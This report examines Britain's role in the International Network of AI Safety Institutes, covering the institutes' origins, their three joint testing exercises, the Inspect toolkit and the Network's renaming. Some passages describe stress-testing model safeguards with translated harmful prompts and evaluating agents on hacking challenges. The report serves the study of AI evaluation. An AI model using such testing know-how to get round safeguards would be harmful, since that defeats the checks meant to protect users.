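# The United Kingdom's Role in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

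## What is the Network, and was the British institute its model?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that cooperate on testing advanced AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An AI safety institute is a public research organisation that examines the most capable AI models for dangers, such as whether they could help someone plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most of this work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The Network has ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. The membership was unchanged in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute listed it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions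 in AI measurement* (2026).

A few companies, nearly all American, build the leading AI models, which people use across the world. A government with no legal authority over these companies can still influence them if other governments adopt its testing methods. Britain is the obvious example because it set up the first institute, outspent the other members in the early years, and became the Network's coordinator in December 2025. The UK government announced the coordinator role in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). British ministers have gone further, claiming that the other countries modelled their institutes on Britain's. If that is true, much of Britain's influence came before the Network existed.

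### From a British taskforce to San Francisco

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, and the taskforce was to concentrate the government's work on the most advanced ones. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, as Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, they made its research arm permanent as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the department's policy staff.

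The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the design. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies and academics. Its first evaluations were to cover misuse (for example, for cybercrime or weapons), harm to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control. Ministers argued that the state should do this work because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models, and because tests involving national security required secret knowledge that only governments held.

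The British institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and has no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Its access to unreleased models rested on pledges the leading companies had made to the taskforce. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) suggest that such pledges were less voluntary than they looked, because a company that refused a government body risked tougher rules later.

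At the second summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*. The UK government published it on 21 May. The leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring accidents and harms, and writing evaluations together. The statement has no timetable, budget or list of members.

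The United States set up the Network. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced it at the Seoul summit, and in September she and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called its first meeting, for 20–21 November in San Francisco. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credits the United States with "spearheading" the initiative and urges it to keep the lead because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies.

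The US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Network's first chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists the meeting's results. The members had agreed a mission statement and a short statement on how to assess risks. They also had a research agenda on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound that AI generates, and the results of a small pilot test led by American, British and Singaporean experts. Pledges for the synthetic-content research came to more than $11 million. The governments of the United States, Australia and South Korea contributed, but Britain's did not. Britain held its own conference in the same city on 21 and 22 November, where AI companies discussed their plans for handling severe risks. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action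 Summit* (2024) describes that conference as separate from the American event.

### Who got in, and what they agreed to

Germany and Italy signed at Seoul but have no seats in the Network. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) explain in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the two take part only through the European Union. EU membership cannot be the whole reason, because France is also a member and has its own seat. Unlike the other two, France was about to host the next summit, and two of its public research bodies had already announced a national programme for evaluating AI. Either fact may explain the French seat, though this is an inference.

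Kenya, by contrast, joined without having signed at Seoul. CSIS noted that, at the time of the launch, neither Kenya's government nor Australia's had said whether it would create an institute. The invitation allowed for this, since members could send experts from an AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". Kenya sent Philip Thigo, its special envoy for technology. It was the only African country in the group, according to *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the Kenyan state broadcaster, KBC. Kenya was most likely included for geographical breadth, which was one of the members' aims. Adan and colleagues found that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or taking decisions, and thought it better described as a gathering of organisations than as an organisation.

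The founding text bears them out. In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four priorities:

- **Research:** advancing work on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** building common best practices for tests, possibly through joint exercises.
- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
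- **Inclusion:** giving countries at all levels of development access to information and technical tools.

Each of the four is qualified. Members will share research and domestic evaluation results "as appropriate", and will pursue common guidance and wider participation "where appropriate". The verbs are "plan", "intend" and "hope". Joint tests are the most concrete item, but the agreement says only that the work "may include" them. The members accepted all of it only "in line with our mandates", so each one's domestic remit comes first. No member promised to run a particular test, share a result or pay a subscription. A member that does nothing therefore breaks no commitment, and Britain, which wants the others to adopt its methods, has to persuade them.

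### Did the others copy Britain?

By the time of the Seoul summit, British ministers were saying that other countries had followed Britain's lead. In the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Sunak said of the British institute that "numerous countries followed suit", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that other nations had answered a "call to arms". By September 2024, the new Labour government was also saying that nations had "raced to establish" testing bodies after Britain's.

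The strongest version of the claim that the British institute was a model for others appears in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It says the British institute "served as the model" for those of the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The entry is not careful. It dates the British institute's change of name to January 2025, a month early, and counts the American institute among those that came later.

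Calling the British institute a model could mean that it came first, that other countries copied its design, or that Britain helped them build their own. The evidence for each claim differs.

Britain was first, though the size of its lead depends on whether its taskforce counts. The taskforce had been at work for about half a year when the Bletchley summit opened, and no other state had a comparable body. But Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the same summit, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records, although the American one started work only in early 2024.

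It is harder to establish that other countries copied the British institute. Araujo and colleagues studied the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan, which they call the "first wave", and found that all three were technical bodies inside government with no regulatory powers. Their mandates were limited to the safety of advanced AI and did not cover AI policy in general. The institutes did research, worked on standards and cooperated with foreign partners and companies, and evaluations were central to all of this work. Araujo and colleagues report that people typically credit Britain with the idea, and they judge that the process leading to Bletchley "heavily influenced" all three institutes.

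Institutes other than those three fit the pattern less closely. The table shows the institutes as they were in 2024, when they were taking shape, using figures from CSIS and from Araujo and colleagues.

| Body | Funding | Main tasks | Regulatory role |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | About £50 million a year | Evaluations, research, international coordination | None |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/25 | Evaluations, standards | None |
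| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Surveys, evaluation methods, standards | None |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Research | None |
| Canadian institute (planned) | C$50 million, period unspecified | Evaluations | None |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations | Enforces the EU's AI Act |

The institutes differed less in staff numbers than in budgets. CSIS put the more established institutes at 20 to 30 people each and expected the EU office's safety unit to have about 50. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen people in the American institute and "dozens of researchers" in the British one.

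The British institute has since grown. Renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it now reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It still has no power to compel developers, and tests leading models before release by arrangement with the companies. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Money on this scale was part of the British design from the beginning. The founding paper offered to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until 2030, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. The other institutes did not reproduce this part of the design. Most had annual budgets near $10 million in 2024, compared with about $65 million for Britain's.

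The bodies also do different work, largely because they have different parent organisations. The American institute was set up in a standards agency, and one of its first products was draft guidance for companies on preventing the misuse of their models. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still presents itself as a centre of "measurement science", and NIST (2026) says the center will also use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Japan put its institute in an agency that promotes information technology and ruled out having the institute do its own research and development. Singapore gave new duties to an existing university centre. The EU began designing an institution to govern AI in 2021, two years before Bletchley, and ended up with a regulator.

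The American case is the strongest evidence against the claim that other countries copied the British institute. The United States announced its institute at the same summit as Britain, so it cannot have watched the British one at work and then imitated it. American officials could have studied the taskforce during the preceding months, so some influence is possible, but the two governments also faced the same problem. Both wanted to understand models that private companies owned, and neither had a law that would force the companies to give access to them. A small technical unit that depends on the companies' consent is a natural answer, and the two governments could have reached it separately.

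The case that the British institute served as a model is stronger for the later bodies. Araujo and colleagues write that Singapore reshaped its centre on the pattern of the first wave, and Japan founded its institute three months after Bletchley. By then, however, there were two examples to follow. Bletchley mainly spread the expectation that a serious government should have a body to represent it at international meetings, and the label spread further than the British design. The same study points out that governments and analysts call several bodies "AI safety institutes" even though they have other official names and duties, partly because those bodies take the institute's place at such meetings.

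The evidence of direct British help is firmer, but it covers only a few partners. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would work closely together, and Britain also set up AI safety partnerships with Canada and France. The British institute housed the secretariat of what is now the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The leaders at Seoul named that report as a common basis for their policies.

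The British institute could offer finished work as well as advice. As of October 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, it was the only one of the first three institutes to have published significant work on concrete evaluations, and it had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Japan planned to adopt evaluations that other institutes had developed. Araujo and colleagues expected Canada and the EU to work at the frontier of testing only as partners of Britain and the United States.

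## What has Britain contributed to the joint tests?

Some members of the Network had started testing models together before the first meeting in San Francisco. The Network ran three exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. The institutes wanted to find out whether they would get the same result if they ran the same test, not whether a particular model was dangerous.

There was reason to doubt that institutes could rely on each other's test results. Suppose one institute reports that a model scores 73 on a reading test and another reports 83. They may have tested different versions of the model, or one may have written better instructions. Until they know the cause, neither can rely on the other's figures, and a government that wants to assess a model has to repeat every test itself. Britain also had an interest in the joint tests because they let other institutes see its methods at work.

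### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The three teams met weekly and recorded their choices. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results on 20 November, the day the San Francisco meeting opened. The teams suspected that two of their three benchmarks were already too easy for leading models, but this hardly mattered because the exercise was a trial of the procedure.

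The clearest lesson came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-mathematics word problems, on which similar methods produced different scores. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples before each question and used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The American and Singaporean institutes even used the same eight examples. Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

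The teams exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together to find the cause, which turned out to be the software around the model. The institutes' grading programs used different methods to pick the final answer out of the model's working. The institutes had also set different limits on the length of the output, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer is marked wrong. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% once the teams had aligned these details. The model had been marked wrong on roughly one problem in sixteen because of the way one team had built the test.

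Britain's score stayed a little below the other two, by more than its stated margin of 0.6 points. The British team used its own worked examples, which may explain the rest of the gap.

The institutes deliberately varied their prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test. The passage does not answer some of the questions, so the test also shows how often a model invents an answer. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

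| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning written out | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to this benchmark | 82.7 |

The same model scored more than nine points higher in the American set-up than in the British one. Singapore's four examples probably explain most of its lead over Britain, since the two teams otherwise prompted in much the same way. The American lead is harder to attribute to a single change, because the team both had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions.

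None of these scores is a mistake. An institute that wants to know the most a model could do for a determined attacker should work hard on its prompts, as the attacker would. Testers call this capability elicitation. An institute might reasonably do less if it wants to know how the model performs for an ordinary user. The institutes can report how they prompted, and preferably a range of scores from several kinds of prompt. They also discussed registering their plans before a test, so that nobody could choose the method after seeing the result.

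Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had supplied reasoning examples only in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages. The Network had many native speakers who could supply examples in those languages.

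### Who led the exercise on languages?

Britain led the cybersecurity half of the second exercise, and Singapore and Japan led the multilingual half, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a paper for a meeting in Paris that February. The later full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), credits Singapore alone with the lead. This does not contradict Britain's role, because the report covers only the multilingual half.

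Britain took part in the multilingual half but did not lead any of it. Members tested whether a model's safeguards hold when the user does not write in English. They translated about 700 prompts, on subjects such as privacy violations and violent crime, into nine languages, and Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The human reviewers also caught errors in the automatic grading, especially in Telugu and Farsi.

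In the cybersecurity half, Britain itself tested Mistral Large on two benchmarks: Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and 13,000 prompts that France had developed for its own use. The British team ran each item ten times, making 130,000 attempts on the French prompts and 800 on Cybench, in English and Korean. Japan also translated the material and compared results in Japanese and English. Members then examined the records with Inspect, the British institute's testing software. The United States contributed to the analysis but no longer led any part of the work.

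The Paris paper gives no scores for the cybersecurity half. The main lesson it reports from the British tests is that the institutes saved time in the review by agreeing on the prompts at the start and using one tool. In the pilot, each institute had prompted the model in its own way, and the teams had to work out the differences afterwards. That is plausible after the trouble with GSM8K, though the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not say how much time was saved. Coordination was also easier because one country ran everything. Several institutes then ran the same British set-up on their own machines, which was a harder trial.

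### Britain's strand of the agent tests

The third exercise tested agents, AI models that plan, use software tools and carry out tasks over many steps. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the results to 17 July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity.

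Singapore's strand covered nine languages. The better of the two agents tested behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language. Models in the earlier chat-based exercise had reached about 99% in their best categories, though the models and tasks differed. Models used as graders disagreed with human reviewers on roughly a quarter of cases.

The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests in the British strand, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined them for the analysis. Britain suggested the code that connected the models to Inspect and supplied HiBayES, a statistical framework for estimating how much each setting matters when many attempts are at the same tasks. The US institute supplied the version of Cybench used, though the United States is not listed among the participants, a first sign that its place in the Network was changing.

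The three members tested two open-weight models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. They used Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks, as well as Cybench. Both benchmarks consist of "capture the flag" problems, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness or solve a puzzle to find a hidden string of text. Every member began with the same baseline, which gave each agent ten attempts at a task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and access to Python and to Bash, a command-line tool. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was 0.7. The members then divided up the variations and changed one setting at a time.

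| Setting | Values or changes | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 2.5 or 5 million | Almost none |
| Number of attempts | Up to 10 | Estimates grew steadier up to about 5 attempts, then levelled off |
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E got worse at high values, Model F barely changed |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Python or Bash removed | No significant effect overall |

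The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any of these settings. In one set of runs with the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 67% of its attempts on Intercode and about 10% on Cybench. A single success rate for hacking tasks would therefore have depended mostly on which tasks the testers picked.

Doubling Model E's token budget on Cybench hardly helped, even though the model had used up its whole budget in about 81% of its failed attempts. This may be because it repeated almost the same reasoning from one step to the next in more than half of all its attempts, as the transcripts show. In one case it wrote that it was giving up, failed to call the tool for doing so correctly, and then wrote that it was giving up again. Model F tended to stop early instead. Seah and colleagues advise testers to find the point at which extra tokens stop improving results and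 to set the limit beyond it. However, they had no results for Model F on Cybench at the higher budget, and they warn that more capable models may make better use of the extra tokens.

Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. The percentages do not measure how many failures the faults caused, because an agent can meet a fault and fail for some other reason, and a better agent could often have worked around the fault. But a tester who looked only at the scores would have blamed the agents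 for every failure. For an institute trying to detect dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, because the model then looks safer than it is.

The published accounts disagree about which model was affected by temperature. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary on UK AISI's website, reports that Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose and that Model E was largely unaffected. The detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues reports the reverse, although the key findings near the end of their report match the website. The detailed analysis deserves more trust because it contains the data, which show that Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Whoever wrote the summary probably swapped the models' labels.

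The testers ran Model F with two additional settings that keep a model from choosing improbable words, and ran Model E without them. This inconsistency, which is awkward for an exercise about comparability, probably explains the different results. The settings reduced the effect of a higher temperature on Model F, so the two models may not differ in their sensitivity to temperature at all.

The British results also cast some doubt on how Singapore ran its own strand. On Intercode, the same model with the same settings succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about half the tasks. Singapore's main results in the second and third exercises came from a single run in each language. Vij and colleagues had repeated a few of their tests beforehand and found the totals consistent enough, which is some reassurance about averages but not much about individual answers.

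### What the exercises leave out

The exercises produced evidence about testing, and only incidentally about AI. Each covered one or two models per test. The full reports on the second and third exercises do not link results to named models, so readers cannot use them to judge a product. The Paris paper warned against treating its results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) likewise describes the third exercise as an effort to improve methods, not to rank models.

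The agents in the British strand were also weak by later standards. When the US institute, by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several models in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71% on the center's own benchmark of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI (2026) used different tasks, so this score is not directly comparable with Model E's score of one-tenth on Cybench. Still, the gap is wide enough that the Network's advice on particular settings needs testing again. The general advice, to check the environment and read the transcripts, should stay useful for longer.

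There is no sign that the Network ran a fourth exercise in 2026. When members met in Seoul that July, the AI Security Institute reported on new guidance for evaluators, which built on such lessons, and on papers by individual institutes, but not on any new joint test. Britain and the United States, however, tested a model together that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI shortly before its planned open-weight release. Unlike the Network's exercises, this test was an arrangement between two countries and was meant to find out what one named, current model could do.

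### Inspect, and who uses it

Singapore did at least as much of the work in the joint tests as Britain. It took part in the pilot, ran the multilingual tests in every language, ran most of its strand of the agent tests, and wrote the guides that human reviewers followed. Any special influence Britain has had on how the others test more likely came through its software.

Inspect is a toolkit for building and running evaluations. A tester specifies the tasks, how the model should attempt them and how to score the results. Inspect then runs the test and keeps a detailed log of what the model did. Other institutes can use the logs to check how a score came about, instead of starting from scratch by hand as the three teams had to with GSM8K. Britain released Inspect in May 2024, half a year before the Network's launch. The UK government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety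 evaluations platform*, presented it as a way to make safety testing consistent around the world.

Many testers have adopted Inspect. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (UK AISI, 2026) counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect and more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has built its testing platform on it. UK AISI says other governments also use Inspect but does not name them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also reports that several national institutes use it, including in the United States.

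American use of Inspect can be confirmed at first hand. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran its agent tests with Inspect's built-in agent. This is a better sign of British influence than the joint exercises, where members might have used Inspect out of courtesy to the country leading the strand. CAISI has ample technical skill of its own and a mandate to promote American interests, yet it chose British software for a test unrelated to the Network.

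But the Americans took only the software from Britain; they wrote two of the benchmarks, set their own token budgets and used their own statistical method to compare the models. An institute can run everything on Inspect and still disagree with Britain about which dangers to test for, or how bad a result has to be before a government should act. Because the software is open source, Britain also cannot attach conditions to its use as it could with money or secret information.

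Inspect has not displaced its main rival in the Network, Singapore's open-source toolkit Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name. The pilot used both tools, and Singapore kept to Moonshot for its part of the two later exercises. A presentation by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists both as the tools of the joint tests.

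## What did renaming the British institute do to relations within the Network?

On 14 February 2025, between the Network's second and third joint tests, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The new name looked like a gesture to the Trump administration, whatever Kyle intended. Axios (2025) reported the change a day before he spoke, alongside the administration's move away from safety as a main goal.

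The renaming was awkward for the other members because several had followed Britain in calling their own bodies AI safety institutes, and the Network had the same words in its name.

### What the institute dropped and what it kept

The main new measure in the speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was a criminal misuse team. It would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess scientific abilities in AI models that have both civilian and military uses. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. The results would go to Britain's allies but not to the public, and he did not say whether "allies"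 meant the Network.

He also said that the institute's scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" and that it was not their job to decide what counts as bias or discrimination. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, in a letter that other parts of his department would deal with bias. One way they would do this was through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias.

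The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Kyle told Onwurah that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Ministers could therefore argue that the new name described work already under way. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start".

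That is largely true of the most dangerous abilities, but less so of harm to society, which the institute's 2023 founding plan had listed among the subjects of its first evaluations. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, focuses on this loss in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She defines security as protection against outside threats and malicious actors, and safety as the full range of risks, intended or not. She says the institute removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" from its public material and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". Within a week of the speech, Tech Brew (2025) cited a Politico report of such edits.

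Rachovitsa overstates the change when she writes that the British and American institutes "now focus only on security risks". The British institute still studies the risk that an AI system could escape human control without anyone intending it, which is a safety risk by her own definition. Her claim is more accurate about discrimination, which Kyle explicitly excluded from the institute's work.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was worried about the new partners. She feared the government would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security, and so clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry. The press release that renamed the institute also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. A different government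 unit had made that deal, but announcing the two together did not help the institute look independent.

Others were less concerned about the name. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who accepted that the institute's name might change but insisted that "the work needs to go on".

### The dispute reaches Vancouver

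The United States renamed its own institute on 3 June 2025, and went further than Britain. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the US Department of Commerce told the renamed body, CAISI, to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Its examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and did not include loss of human control. CAISI was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The task of guarding against foreign regulation directly concerns the Network, because one member, the EU AI Office, enforces a law that applies to American companies.

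Most of what is public about the members' reactions comes from a series of interviews that Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, gave to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. In the first, reported in Choonsik Yoo's *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network* (2025), Kim played down the American name change. He thought it showed that the Trump administration wanted to go on leading, with its institute as the "center" of the group. A month later, in Yoo's *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* (2025), he acknowledged that the British and American name changes had "stirred speculation" about the Network's direction.

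The members met in Vancouver in mid-July. According to Yoo's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025), they discussed a proposal to rename the Network but did not approve it, because some members objected. They agreed to keep working together on safety research even though their governments' approaches were diverging.

It is less certain who made the proposal. Rachovitsa, writing in November, says that the United States and Britain did. MLex reports that it came "following the UK and US rebranding", which could mean that those two countries made it or only that it came afterwards. A later MLex report, from December, refers to "UK-led calls" for a new name, which supports Rachovitsa's claim about Britain, but she is the only source for the claim about the United States.

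The objectors' names are not public. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists nine of the ten members as present, all but Kenya, and does not mention the dispute in its account of the meeting. If Rachovitsa is right about the proposers, the opposition probably came from the other seven. South Korea may have been one of the objectors, since Rachovitsa quotes Kim as responding to the tensions with the words "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear", but he could have said this and still supported a new name. In a group without formal voting rules, a few reluctant members were apparently enough to stop the change.

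### How far did the United States withdraw?

Rachovitsa also writes that the United States distanced itself from the Network by staying out of the second and third joint tests. She is right about the third test, for which UK AISI lists nine participants, every member except the United States.

The American role in the second exercise is less clear. Vij and colleagues do not list the United States among the participants in its multilingual half, but the Network's summary for the Paris meeting credits the Americans with "input and analysis" in the cybersecurity half. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which records every member's role in all three exercises. They give the United States a minor part in the second, on evidence they grade as low, and none in the third.

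The renaming cannot be the reason the American role in the Network's joint testing shrank. The Americans led the pilot in autumn 2024, but their role had already shrunk by the second test. The Network prepared its summary of that test for a meeting on 11 and 12 February 2025, before Kyle went to Munich and Britain renamed its institute. The change of government in Washington that January is a more likely reason, though no American statement confirms it.

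*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, is harsher. It describes the United States as having withdrawn from "joint testing commitments" and the Network's coordinating function as "increasingly nominal". The first phrase is wrong, because the founding text committed nobody to any test. The second is partly justified, since the Network has published no joint test since July 2025. But the United States attended the Vancouver meeting, hosted the next one, and tested a Chinese model with Britain in July 2026. Britain loses little when the United States stops testing with the whole group, because it is the closest American partner and the two still test together. Canada and Kenya, which have no documented record of running a model in any of the three exercises, have more reason to regret the absence of a well-equipped partner.

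### Why did the Network drop "safety"?

By October, Kim was saying in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) that the institutes themselves were turning from theoretical threats posed by the models to malicious uses of AI. He added that cooperation remained strong despite American policy.

The members met again in early December, in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. On 8 December Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported that the group had taken its present name, which refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. They had seen a draft document that explained the change as a "re-focus" of priorities. The next day, the UK government confirmed the name and Britain's appointment as coordinator. Within five months, members who had blocked a new name had accepted one, and none of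 them has publicly explained why.

One possible reason the Network changed its name is pressure from Britain and the United States. The best evidence is in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025), where Kim confirmed that the new name followed "UK-led calls" to abandon the old one. Kim was a participant and had no obvious motive for exaggerating Britain's part. But he said in the same interview that the main reason was the need to realign the group's priorities with rapid changes in AI. Both reasons may be true. The new name also doesn't include "security", the word Britain had chosen at home, so if British officials wanted the others to adopt it, they got only part of what they asked for.

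The official explanation, that the Network was turning to the science of measurement, fits its later work. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, which appears in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat it. They could not settle whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing under test could lead to real harm. That is a surprising question for safety institutes to leave open, and it suggests that more than the name had changed. In July 2026 the members completed their first guidance for evaluators, which the AI Security Institute says builds on a NIST document.

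But measurement was hardly a new interest, since all three joint tests had been about method. The Network seems instead to have pushed its other work into the background. As late as Vancouver, the members had published a research agenda, led by Australia and Canada, on the risks of AI-generated content. The official reason fairly describes what the Network does, but it does not explain why the members needed a new name in December when they had refused one in July. Work published after the change may also result from the new priorities, so it is weak evidence of what caused them.

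The members may also have wanted to make it easier for the United States to stay. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told a UN debate that his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI (Axios, 2025). By then the word "safety" was unwelcome in the American administration. Rachovitsa reports that NIST had told scientists working with CAISI to remove "AI safety" from the skills they were expected to have. In 2026, after San Diego, NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement science (The National, 2026).

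American officials could defend membership of a network for "measurement" much more easily at home, and CAISI soon did so. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the center presents itself as the Network's founder and says it takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts continued membership among the steps the United States has taken on AI safety. The new name suited Washington, but this evidence does not show that the Americans would have left without it. They had attended the Vancouver meeting under the old name, and no known statement by a member gives keeping the Americans in the Network as a reason for the change.

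The most likely account combines the three. Britain asked for a new name, and the reluctant members agreed once the wording described work they were already doing and caused the Americans no trouble at home. This is an inference that the minutes of the San Diego meeting could disprove.

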